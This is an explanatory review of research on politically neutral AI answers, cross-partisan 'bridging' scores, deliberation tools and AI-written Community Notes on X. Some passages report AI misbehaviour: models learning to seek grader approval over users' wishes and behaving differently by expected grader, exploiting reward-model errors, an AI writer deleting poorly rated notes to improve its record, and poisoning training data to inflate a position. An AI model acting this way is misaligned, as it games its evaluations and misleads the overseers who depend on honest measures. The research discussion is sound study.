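An answer can be politically neutral and still please nobody. Stray and colleagues give the example of a refusal, which favors neither party but doesn't help anyone. Approval from both sides is a stricter test than neutrality because people can also rate an answer poorly for being empty or confusing.

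The slant survey found that neutral answers can be popular. When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted.

PARETO seems to contradict this, since its participants slightly preferred arguments for their own side. This may be because people often don't notice slant when they agree with it, as in the experiments on flattery. Participants' fairness ratings for balanced answers and for arguments for their own side differed by at most about 2%, so many of them apparently thought a one-sided answer was fair when it took their side.

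#### The labs' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models with AI graders instead of human raters. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts that test for five kinds of bias, such as voicing personal opinions or covering only one side. OpenAI's models showed the most bias on emotionally charged prompts, particularly liberal ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives to check whether a model helps equally with both. Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and GPT-5 scored 89%. Grok could score well on this test and still seem left-leaning in Hall's survey, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still take a side when answering a neutral question.

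Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and reports that AI graders' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. AI graders can also be too lenient. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

### The case for equal approval

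Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues for maximum equal approval, which turns Wikipedia's approach to neutrality into something a survey can measure. Wikipedia editors aim for an article that all the major participants in a dispute accept as a fair account of their views. Stray prefers this approach to two alternatives. A chatbot trained never to change anyone's political views would have to hide good arguments, and one that states only true facts can still mislead people by leaving some out.

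One can seek equal approval from both sides without believing that they are equally right. Stray argues that people deserve equal respect even when their ideas don't, and that a society is better off if opponents trust the same source of information. Professional mediators try to keep both parties' trust for a similar reason.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, but that developers should still try to approximate it. PARETO fits this view reasonably well, because even the balanced answers were not perfectly even and pleased some people much more than others.

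#### False balance

The most serious objection is that an answer can mislead people by presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. PARETO mostly avoids such cases because its questions are about values. Its climate question, for example, is whether to tax carbon emissions, not whether the climate is changing.

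Participants rarely complained of false balance. Only 4% of the responses to balanced answers were strongly negative, and an AI model that sorted the comments found this complaint in 10% of those. That is about four in every 1,000 responses, although the team didn't search the milder responses for complaints. But the low number is weak evidence about whether the answers misled anyone, since people who have been misled seldom know it.

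Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies mix facts with values. They also expect raters to mark down misleading arguments for the other side, which should make the winning answer more accurate. The accurate vaccine notes on X give this some support, but Stray and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for future work, and PARETO didn't test it.

Selecting for equal approval may also reward vagueness, which the reply does not address. Suppose one side believes a false claim about the effects of a carbon tax. Repeating the claim will lose approval from the other side and correcting it will lose approval from the believers, so the highest equal approval may go to an answer that avoids the subject. The comments on PARETO partly fit this worry. Among people who liked an answer, 24% praised the accuracy of default answers and 10% their use of evidence, compared with 13% and 3% for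 balanced answers. However, the balanced answers had to fit two arguments into 150 words, so they may have had less room for evidence.

Hall would have models stay neutral only where evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state the facts plainly where the evidence is overwhelming. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled, which Hall admits is enormously difficult.

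#### Who counts as a side

PARETO has two sides per issue because the team chose questions with two answers. Many disputes have more than two sides, and an answer that covers every position would be long and hard to read. Stray suspects that three to five groups may be the practical limit for a survey.

Someone therefore has to leave out fringe views. Stray would not include the case for a flat earth in every answer about the planet's shape, but would have a chatbot address it if the user believed the earth was flat. More generally, Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which views to include by how many people hold them, not by how plausible they are. If an answer has room for four sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population is guaranteed representation, but a group of 10% is not.

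Deciding which positions count as sides by their number of supporters gives attackers another way to influence the answers. Stray warns that someone could make a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in a model's training data. Once the position counted as a side, every answer would need approval from that position's supporters, so the attacker wouldn't have to push any particular answer up or down.

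Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one, and that people usually disagree about which side has more power. They also argue that favoring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source. The first reply helps only if the weaker group is one of the sides, which the low-income students in the Pell Grant example are not.

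### Paid raters and fixed answers

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives. More women than men took part, but this may not matter much because age, sex and similar traits had little effect on ratings.

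The small number of ratings per answer is a bigger limitation for training. About 19 people rated each of the 1,600 answers, or roughly nine per side. If one of the nine switched from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", that side's score would fall by 0.11. The averages across all 20 issues are much more reliable than a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. A developer would probably have to train a reward model on the whole dataset to get a usable reward.

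Participants also stated their own positions, so a developer using the same method with a more motivated crowd would need a way to check which side each person was on.

People's ratings also may not predict which AI they would choose to use. Approval in PARETO correlated strongly with saying one would use the AI again, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a neutral chatbot could succeed commercially. But Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer personalized chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed. Someone who approves of a balanced answer in a 12-minute survey might still return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

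Finally, everyone who rated a given PARETO answer saw the same text, whereas a chatbot with memory can write a different answer for each user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured this just before the November 2026 midterm elections. In the study, 160 Americans asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. In 576 answers to requests for voting advice, AI judges found only two outright recommendations. The project calls these results preliminary. They suggest that the difference comes from what the answers emphasize, which would be hard for users to notice because they see only their own version.

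## Experiments that train or select models by predicted agreement

PARETO needed more than 7,400 people to rate 1,600 answers. A language model in training can write far more answers than that, so a developer who wants to reward agreement will probably have to predict most of the ratings. The developer can then have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the best predicted score, which leaves the language model unchanged, or train the language model with the predicted score as its reward. Nearly all the experiments so far use the first method, selection. They show whether choosing by predicted agreement yields good answers, but not what a language model would learn if it were rewarded for agreement thousands of times.

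### Statements a whole group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, wanted a language model to write statements that small groups with mixed opinions would accept. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, and asked them questions such as whether to renationalize the railways. Their system works in four steps:

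1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion.
2. Chinchilla, a language model made by DeepMind, reads the question and the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model takes one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how strongly that person would agree with it. It does this for every person and every candidate.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions into one number per candidate, and the candidate with the highest number wins.

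The welfare function is

W = [average of u_i^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

where u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. If α is 0, W is the plain average. As α approaches 1, W ranks candidates by the product of the scores, much as Polis does with groups. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts, which is the idea behind max-min agreement. But these scores belong to individuals, not to political sides.

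Bakker and colleagues trained Chinchilla on statements that people had rated highly for quality. They chose not to filter these by agreement, because they wanted the model to keep proposing varied positions. The system used predicted agreement mainly to choose among candidate statements.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those from versions of Chinchilla that had only received instructions or examples. Most of that gain seems to have come from better writing. On the study's statistical scale, training on high-quality statements raised agreement by 0.40, and selecting by predicted agreement added another 0.12. Participants also preferred the best chosen statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although the group members hadn't been trying to write something everyone could accept. In about 41% of the rounds that began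 with a disagreement, at least one statement got some agreement from everyone.

The statements reflected members' particular opinions, not just pleasant generalities. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

The choice of welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. Choosing by the plain average left the least satisfied member about as satisfied as choosing by the minimum did. PARETO's results were similar, but these groups were too small to test what happens when one side heavily outnumbers the other.

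### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next system kept the basic design but changed how it combined the predictions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking and simulates a ranked-choice election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that this has an advantage over averaging the strength of people's preferences, which lets them gain influence by exaggerating. The election method also prevents several near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

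The group then writes criticisms of the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one. Participants preferred the revised version in 64–68% of comparisons. They also preferred statements written with access to their criticisms over new ones written without them, so the improvement didn't come only from seeing a second draft.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, they randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, trained them, and offered a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found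 the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

#### Effects on division

The groups were less divided after mediation. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80–20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not converge.

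These changes are in ideological polarization on single questions, measured before and after a session of about an hour. They don't show whether people came to like their opponents more or whether the effect lasted. The AI may not have been essential, because opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the system's first statements gave that view a matching weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. The main results also held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, though opinions on Brexit didn't change.

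#### Criticism of consensus as a goal

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a fair account of an ongoing disagreement.

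The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so the statement it writes for an ill-informed group may be ill-informed too. The experiments also assumed that people took part in good faith, so they don't show how the system would handle a coordinated group. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

### Supernotes and the simulated jury

Many community notes never reach the public because each one covers only part of the story or sounds partisan. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, used a language model to merge such notes into one that people on both sides might find helpful. For each post, their system works as follows:

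1. GPT-4o-mini reads the post and different subsets of its proposed notes, and writes 100 merged candidates.
2. A neural network trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings predicts how a particular rater would judge each candidate. It represents the rater by just two numbers, their rater factor and their leniency.
3. The system draws a random jury from the real raters and simulates one rating from each. If the network gives "helpful" a 60% chance, that juror has a 60% chance of voting "helpful".
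4. Keeping the jurors' two numbers fixed, the system uses the Community Notes model to compute a predicted note intercept from the simulated ratings.
5. Filters remove candidates that are biased or speculative, add new links, or run over 280 characters. The remaining candidate with the highest intercept becomes the Supernote.

The random votes in step 3 make the jury more realistic. When De and colleagues gave every juror their single most likely rating, too many ratings came out as "helpful", and the predicted scores were off by 0.16 on average. Simulating the uncertainty in each rating reduced the error to 0.09. On past posts, the jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as guessing would. For posts with more than three notes, this fell to 49%. Choosing among 100 similar candidates is probably even harder.

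#### What human readers preferred

De and colleagues then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each saw 12 posts from a set of 100 and compared the Supernote with the best existing unpublished note, without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. When the team ran the participants' ratings through the Community Notes model, the Supernotes scored an average of 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24.

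The average of 0.32 is below the 0.40 a note needs for publication, even though the team had included only posts whose Supernote the simulated jury scored above 0.40. One reason may be that each note had only about five human ratings, and the Community Notes formula scores such notes conservatively.

The jury's errors could be another reason. Suppose all 100 candidates should score 0.30, and the predictions are off by 0.09 on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The candidate with the largest overestimate would get a predicted score of about 0.58. Candidates for the same post share many of their errors, so the real inflation should be smaller. But picking the highest prediction still tends to pick an overestimate, and the problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

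In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. The jury therefore helped, but much of the Supernotes' advantage probably came from merging several notes. De and colleagues didn't compare the predicted intercept with a plain average of the same predicted ratings, so the result doesn't show that bridging made the jury useful.

They also didn't have experts check the Supernotes for accuracy. The filters check that links work and come from existing notes, but not that the linked pages support the claims. The language model has less room to invent things because it works only from existing notes, but it could still repeat a mistake that several contributors made.

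### Using the predicted score as a reward

De and colleagues used the jury's scores to choose among GPT-4o-mini's notes but did not train the model on them. Li and colleagues propose training on such scores in RLCF, with the expected note intercept as the reward. Their reward model would predict ratings by type of rater rather than the final score directly, so a developer could see which side disliked a note and change the scoring formula without collecting new ratings.

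#### Why training could produce bland text

Suppose a note contains a true but contested fact, and the reward model predicts an average rating of 0.90 from the left and 0.50 from the right. The midpoint is 0.70. If we ignore the penalties and subtract X's typical values for general generosity and leniency, the reward is about 0.36. Without the fact, the predicted ratings are 0.72 on both sides and the reward rises to 0.38, so training would favor leaving the fact out. Under max-min agreement the incentive would be much stronger, because the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.72.

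Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem. They expect a model trained only to maximize the predicted score to settle quickly into a safe, bland style, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles, framings or kinds of research. That might keep the notes varied, but it wouldn't necessarily bring back a missing fact.

The selection experiments show little sign of blandness so far. Participants thought the Supernotes gave more context than existing notes and covered more of a post's claims, and outside judges found the Habermas Machine informative. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short statements that say little. Selection also optimizes the score less strongly than training does, because it can only choose among texts the model already writes, while training can gradually move the model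 towards texts it would hardly ever have written.

#### Errors in the predicted ratings

The same difference makes prediction errors more dangerous. A selected note may benefit from one lucky error, but a model in training can learn what causes the errors and exploit them in every answer. If the reward model wrongly predicts that right-leaning raters like any note with an official-looking source, the language model will learn to add such sources, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

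*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that a reward model may also be less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data or that write in non-standard English. A bridging reward could then appear to weight both sides equally while predicting one side's views badly. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions made about them. As a similar safeguard, an AI lab could collect fresh ratings from both sides throughout training and compare them with the predictions, separately for each side.

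False but persuasive text is harder to guard against, because human raters may believe it too. Li and colleagues worry that more capable models could assemble seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim. They propose having one AI attack a note and check its sources while another defends it, so that raters see the flaws before they vote. This should improve the ratings, but the reward model would benefit only if it were trained on them.

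Simulated raters would also change how brigading works. Attackers can't serve on a simulated jury, but they can vote on the older notes it learned from. The reward model might then spread the effect to answers no attacker had voted on. None of these studies tested how many hostile ratings that would take.

#### Whether anyone has done it

No published study appears to have trained a language model on a predicted bridging score. The closest known system is CN Grok, a version of xAI's Grok model that writes notes for X. Miller and colleagues say it received extra training, based on Community Notes data, to improve its research, judgment and presentation. It is unclear from their description whether the reward included a bridging score.

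X's system selects notes using a prediction related to cross-partisan agreement. CN Grok writes up to three candidate notes for a post, and a small model called ClaimOpinion picks the best. ClaimOpinion learned from raters' stated reasons and from notes' eventual statuses, which depend on the bridging algorithm. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. Other models then reject notes that seem unlikely to be published, and human contributors rate the rest.

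Other labs may find this approach hard to copy. Miller and colleagues note that X prohibits using its API or content to train foundation or frontier models, so other labs might have to collect their own ratings.

The name RLCF can also refer to training that doesn't use cross-partisan agreement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports training with "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but the feedback comes from citations of scientific papers. Its preference model learned to predict which of two items was better received, which is a measure of popularity.

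#### Learning to please the grader

A model may learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

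The experiment did not involve bridging, but the same problem could arise there. Replacing an ordinary grader with a simulated cross-partisan jury changes which answers score well, but it doesn't obviously stop the model from learning to write whatever its grader rewards. Such a model might write balanced answers when it expects the jury to score them and flatter users when it expects thumbs-up votes. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same prompt several times, naming a different grader each time, and checking whether the answer changes.

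### Agreement on principles instead of answers

A developer can also seek agreement on general rules and leave an AI to apply them, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues did in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Their work builds on Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to guide a model's behavior. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) report in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements for a public version of the list and cast 38,252 votes on them. The project used agreement across groups to choose which statements would become principles, and the final constitution had 75 clauses.

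Participants cast about 38 votes each on average, and the votes were collected once, whereas a bridging reward needs ratings or predictions for every answer. Anyone can read 75 clauses and object to them, which is much harder to do with a reward model. Brigading should also be difficult if organizers recruit the voters and close the vote before training begins.

The drawback of voting on principles is that people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Both sides might approve a rule that a chatbot should be fair, then disagree sharply over whether its answer on affirmative action was fair. The vote settles only the wording, so the model that applies the principles makes the difficult decisions. A developer could check those decisions by asking people on both sides to rate the model's answers.

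### Choosing raters who match the public

Sana and colleagues instead changed who supplies the ratings but not how they are counted. They chose raters by sortition, the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose members. Their data came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which 1,394 people rated chatbot answers and gave details about themselves.

The study set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. It then trained small Llama models using either a "hard panel" or a "soft panel". The hard panel used only the ratings of 145 people drawn in one lottery. The soft panel used everyone's ratings, weighted in proportion to each person's chance of being drawn.

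To test the results, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses and rank the models' answers by how well they followed the clause.

| Ratings used for training | Raters | Answer pairs | Rank for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
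| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |

The hard panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, although it had a tenth of the data. The soft panel's model won only 52.0%.

Representativeness may not explain most of the hard panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training target is the average of the targets for all the hard panels the lottery could draw. If matching the public were the main cause, the soft panel might do nearly as well. The lead could instead come from the particular 145 people drawn or from training repeatedly on a small dataset. When the researchers retrained the models so that each changed by a similar total amount, the ranking stayed the same, but they drew only one panel for the main experiment. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, so it matched Americans on demographic quotas more than on nationality.

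Sortition corrects an unrepresentative pool of raters, but it doesn't require the raters to agree. If 60% of a representative panel preferred a partisan answer, ordinary training on the panel's choices would still favor that answer. The quotas also left out political party, so the actual panel could have leaned to one side. A developer could use sortition to recruit raters within each political side, then use bridging to combine their ratings. This would prevent an unrepresentative set of activists from speaking for either side.

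### Training for consistency without raters

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for political balance, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They were concerned about bias that readers can't see in a single answer, which might seem reasonable on its own. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a narrower critique.

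They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. About half the prompts rewarded direct, useful answers. For the other half, an AI wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning example on each topic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them. The reward for these prompts was

reward = balance × helpfulness

Balance was highest at the midpoint of the scale. The two scores were multiplied, so a broken answer scored zero and a noncommittal answer scored low, however balanced it was.

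GPT-5.5 judged the finished model's answers to matched pairs of requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In the table, "even treatment" measures whether the paired answers used similar rhetoric, and "helpfulness" is the average usefulness of the answers.

| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
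| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of whether a model helps equally with requests from opposing perspectives. The test's prompts are quite different from the training questions, so the model had probably learned more than the style of those questions. By contrast, giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions about even-handedness made them more even-handed but reduced their helpfulness by about as much.

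Phan and colleagues' results are useful evidence about blandness. They explain that a model rewarded only for balance is pushed towards hedging and refusal, while one rewarded only for helpfulness is pushed to adopt whatever slant the user asks for. Combining the rewards appears to have prevented both problems. The same approach could work for bridging if a developer multiplied the predicted agreement score by separate scores for helpfulness and accuracy. Its weakness would be that the language model could also learn to exploit the judges that provide those scores.

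Removing human raters prevents brigading, but the AI judge and the example answers then determine what counts as balanced. If the left-leaning examples are more extreme than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them will lean left, and the model will learn that lean. Phan and colleagues checked for this kind of asymmetry, but they did not test examples written and labeled by people. They also note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the position most people could agree on.

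Consistent treatment doesn't guarantee approval from both sides either. Equally harsh critiques of Christianity and Islam would score well for even treatment, but many Christians and Muslims might dislike them. Phan and colleagues didn't ask people on opposing sides to rate the trained model's answers. A survey like PARETO could collect those ratings, along with ratings of GPT-5.4's balanced answers for comparison.

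## AI-written notes judged by Community Notes raters

On X, contributors on opposing sides have rated AI-written notes since September 2025, but Phan and colleagues didn't collect such ratings for their model's answers. The notes' bridging scores come only from human raters, whereas the Supernotes study relied mostly on predicted scores, as RLCF would.

### How AI accounts earn the right to write

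X announced its AI writer program on July 1, 2025. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes its hope that ratings would help developers build AI that is "increasingly accurate, less biased, and broadly helpful". Miller and colleagues explain the process:

1. X sends the AI account a list of posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true.
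2. A new account writes practice notes that contributors don't rate. Automated checks examine its latest 50 for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording.
3. Once the account passes, contributors see its notes with a label saying that AI wrote them. X scores these notes with the same formula as human ones.
4. The account's daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

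The daily limit is a form of steering because a developer who raises their hit rate from 10% to 20% can publish ten times as many notes. This gives developers a strong reason to keep adjusting their prompts and filters, even if they never train a model. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 had published a note for rating, and 19 were still active.

### One AI writer and its human rivals

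In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 through January 2026, using existing models that they didn't train. They instructed a Grok model to search for evidence and to include left, center and right outlets. GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note, and wrote none for about 36% of posts. For the rest, they prompted it to write a short note that people with different viewpoints would approve of. Automated checks removed notes with broken links or opinionated wording.

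The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. In total, 42,521 contributors gave these notes 108,169 ratings. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

These averages give a note with one rating as much weight as a note with hundreds. Li and Bakker's main analysis uses the individual ratings instead, and allows for differences in raters' leniency and between notes. On the usual rating scale from 0 to 1, it estimates

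AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

where f is the rater factor, negative on the left and positive on the right. For a rater exactly in the center, the advantage is about ten points out of 100. The squared term reduces it towards both extremes, and the middle term makes the decline steeper on the right. At −0.5 the advantage is still ten points, but at +0.5 it is only about one.

At those two positions, the model predicts average ratings of 0.75 and 0.73 for human notes, and 0.85 and 0.75 for AI notes. The midpoint is almost six points higher for AI notes, but the lower side's rating is only about one point higher, because AI notes pleased the two sides less evenly. The size of their lead therefore depends on how a developer measures agreement, and it would nearly disappear under a max-min score, which counts only the lower side's rating.

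Li and Bakker also made a stricter comparison, using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. They ran the Community Notes formula on these 13,721 ratings, and AI notes scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.18 for human notes. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small relative to the 0.40 a note needs to be published. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

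Contributors can say why they liked or disliked a note. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources and unbiased language, and less likely to call them argumentative. But when contributors found some fault, they said the note wasn't needed in 37% of ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer often corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

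The advantage among centrist raters was largest on health, at 17 points, compared with 11 points on politics and elections. On posts about AI-generated images and video, it was about three points, too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Bakker suggest giving the writer tools such as reverse image search for those posts.

### Why better ratings didn't mean more published notes

X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, even though raters liked the AI notes better. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post, while people could write one at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first.

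Earlier notes are visible for longer and are placed more prominently. The median human note received 51 ratings, while the median AI note received 22. This lowered the AI notes' scores because the Community Notes formula penalizes notes with few ratings. Under Laprevotte's version of the formula, a note with 22 ratings keeps about 71% of the score it would approach with unlimited ratings of the same kind, compared with 85% for a note with 51.

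Li and Bakker checked this explanation in two ways:

- Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.
- Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, it published 21.6% and 22.8%.

Neither difference was statistically significant. Exposure therefore seems to account for most of the human lead, but removing it leaves humans and AI roughly tied rather than putting AI ahead. Both checks have weaknesses. Published notes attract more ratings, so requiring at least 30 ratings partly selects notes that have already succeeded. The one-hour comparison included only 405 notes.

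Some AI writers have since overcome the late start. X gives accounts with good records a longer list of posts that fewer users have flagged. In June 2026, a tenth of the posts on the longest list reached it within nine minutes of being posted. X's own AI account, the Community Writer, posted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

### Two dozen AI writers

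*AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), by the free-market US think tank R Street Institute, covers a much larger set of notes. It includes 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and about 392,000 human notes, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, the opposite of Li and Bakker's result.

| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
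|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614, from one writer | 31,464, from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts as the AI notes | About 392,000, on any post |
| AI notes published | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes published | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The choice of human notes probably explains most of the conflict. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that enough users had flagged to reach an AI writer. R Street counted human notes on every kind of post, including obscure ones where a note may never get enough ratings. Human notes therefore did twice as well in Li and Bakker's sample as in R Street's. Li and Bakker's AI writer also did somewhat worse than the average in R Street's data, although it had a larger share of its notes reach the public than 85% of individual human writers did.

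R Street's human figure also includes notes that X would never publish. About 17.6% of human notes said a post was not misleading, and AI accounts can't submit such notes. Leaving them out would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

R Street found that AI notes did better than human notes in every main topic category, including politics, where X published 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. This suggests that AI writers weren't succeeding just by avoiding difficult subjects. But R Street didn't compare notes on the same posts, so AI writers may still have chosen easier posts within each topic.

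#### Notes that reached a verdict

R Street also compared AI and human notes using only those that contributors' ratings had moved to Currently Rated Helpful or Currently Rated Not Helpful. Of these, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were rated helpful. R Street treats this as a purer measure of quality because it doesn't count notes as failures when too few people rated them.

However, it leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes. Some of these had plenty of ratings, but X held them back because their support came mainly from one side. A bridging score is meant to detect this kind of failure, so the percentage published may be a better measure of cross-partisan approval, despite its problems with exposure.

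A writer can also improve its verdict rate by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. X's Community Writer was doing this by June 2026, and Miller and colleagues report that it lowered the number of notes with a "not helpful" verdict.

### Results since March 2026

Later data also favor AI notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X had published 14.1% of the AI notes and 9.0% of the human notes written between February and early May 2026. Like R Street's analysis, it compares notes from across the platform, not pairs on the same posts.

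AI writers' share of notes grew quickly. In March, they wrote 12.7% of all proposed notes. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones.

Many of the AI-written notes seem to be extra coverage. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that daily published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human-written proposal, and 30% had no AI proposal. But so few operators write half the notes that a blind spot shared by their models could affect much of what readers see. Bridging might stop a slanted note, but it can't supply one that no AI writer proposed.

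### What prompting and selection achieved

Li and Bakker's AI note writer shows that a developer can win approval from both sides with prompts, searches and filters. The approval came from volunteers judging notes on real posts, which makes it stronger evidence than a small survey. But the raters knew that AI had written the notes, and neither field study shows whether this changed their ratings. Neither study trained a model on the bridging score.

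Success also depended on which notes a writer chose to submit. In June 2026, the Community Writer received about 683,000 posts from X's longest list. A filter that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note kept 17% of them. The system drafted notes on about 77,000 posts, submitted notes on about 9,000, and got a note published on 946. The filter also removed some posts that went on to get a published human note, reducing the list's coverage of such posts from 73.4% to 55.8%.

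A chatbot can write several answers and pick the best, but unlike an AI note writer, it can't skip most questions just because they are unlikely to produce agreement. The publication rates on X are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot could satisfy both sides.

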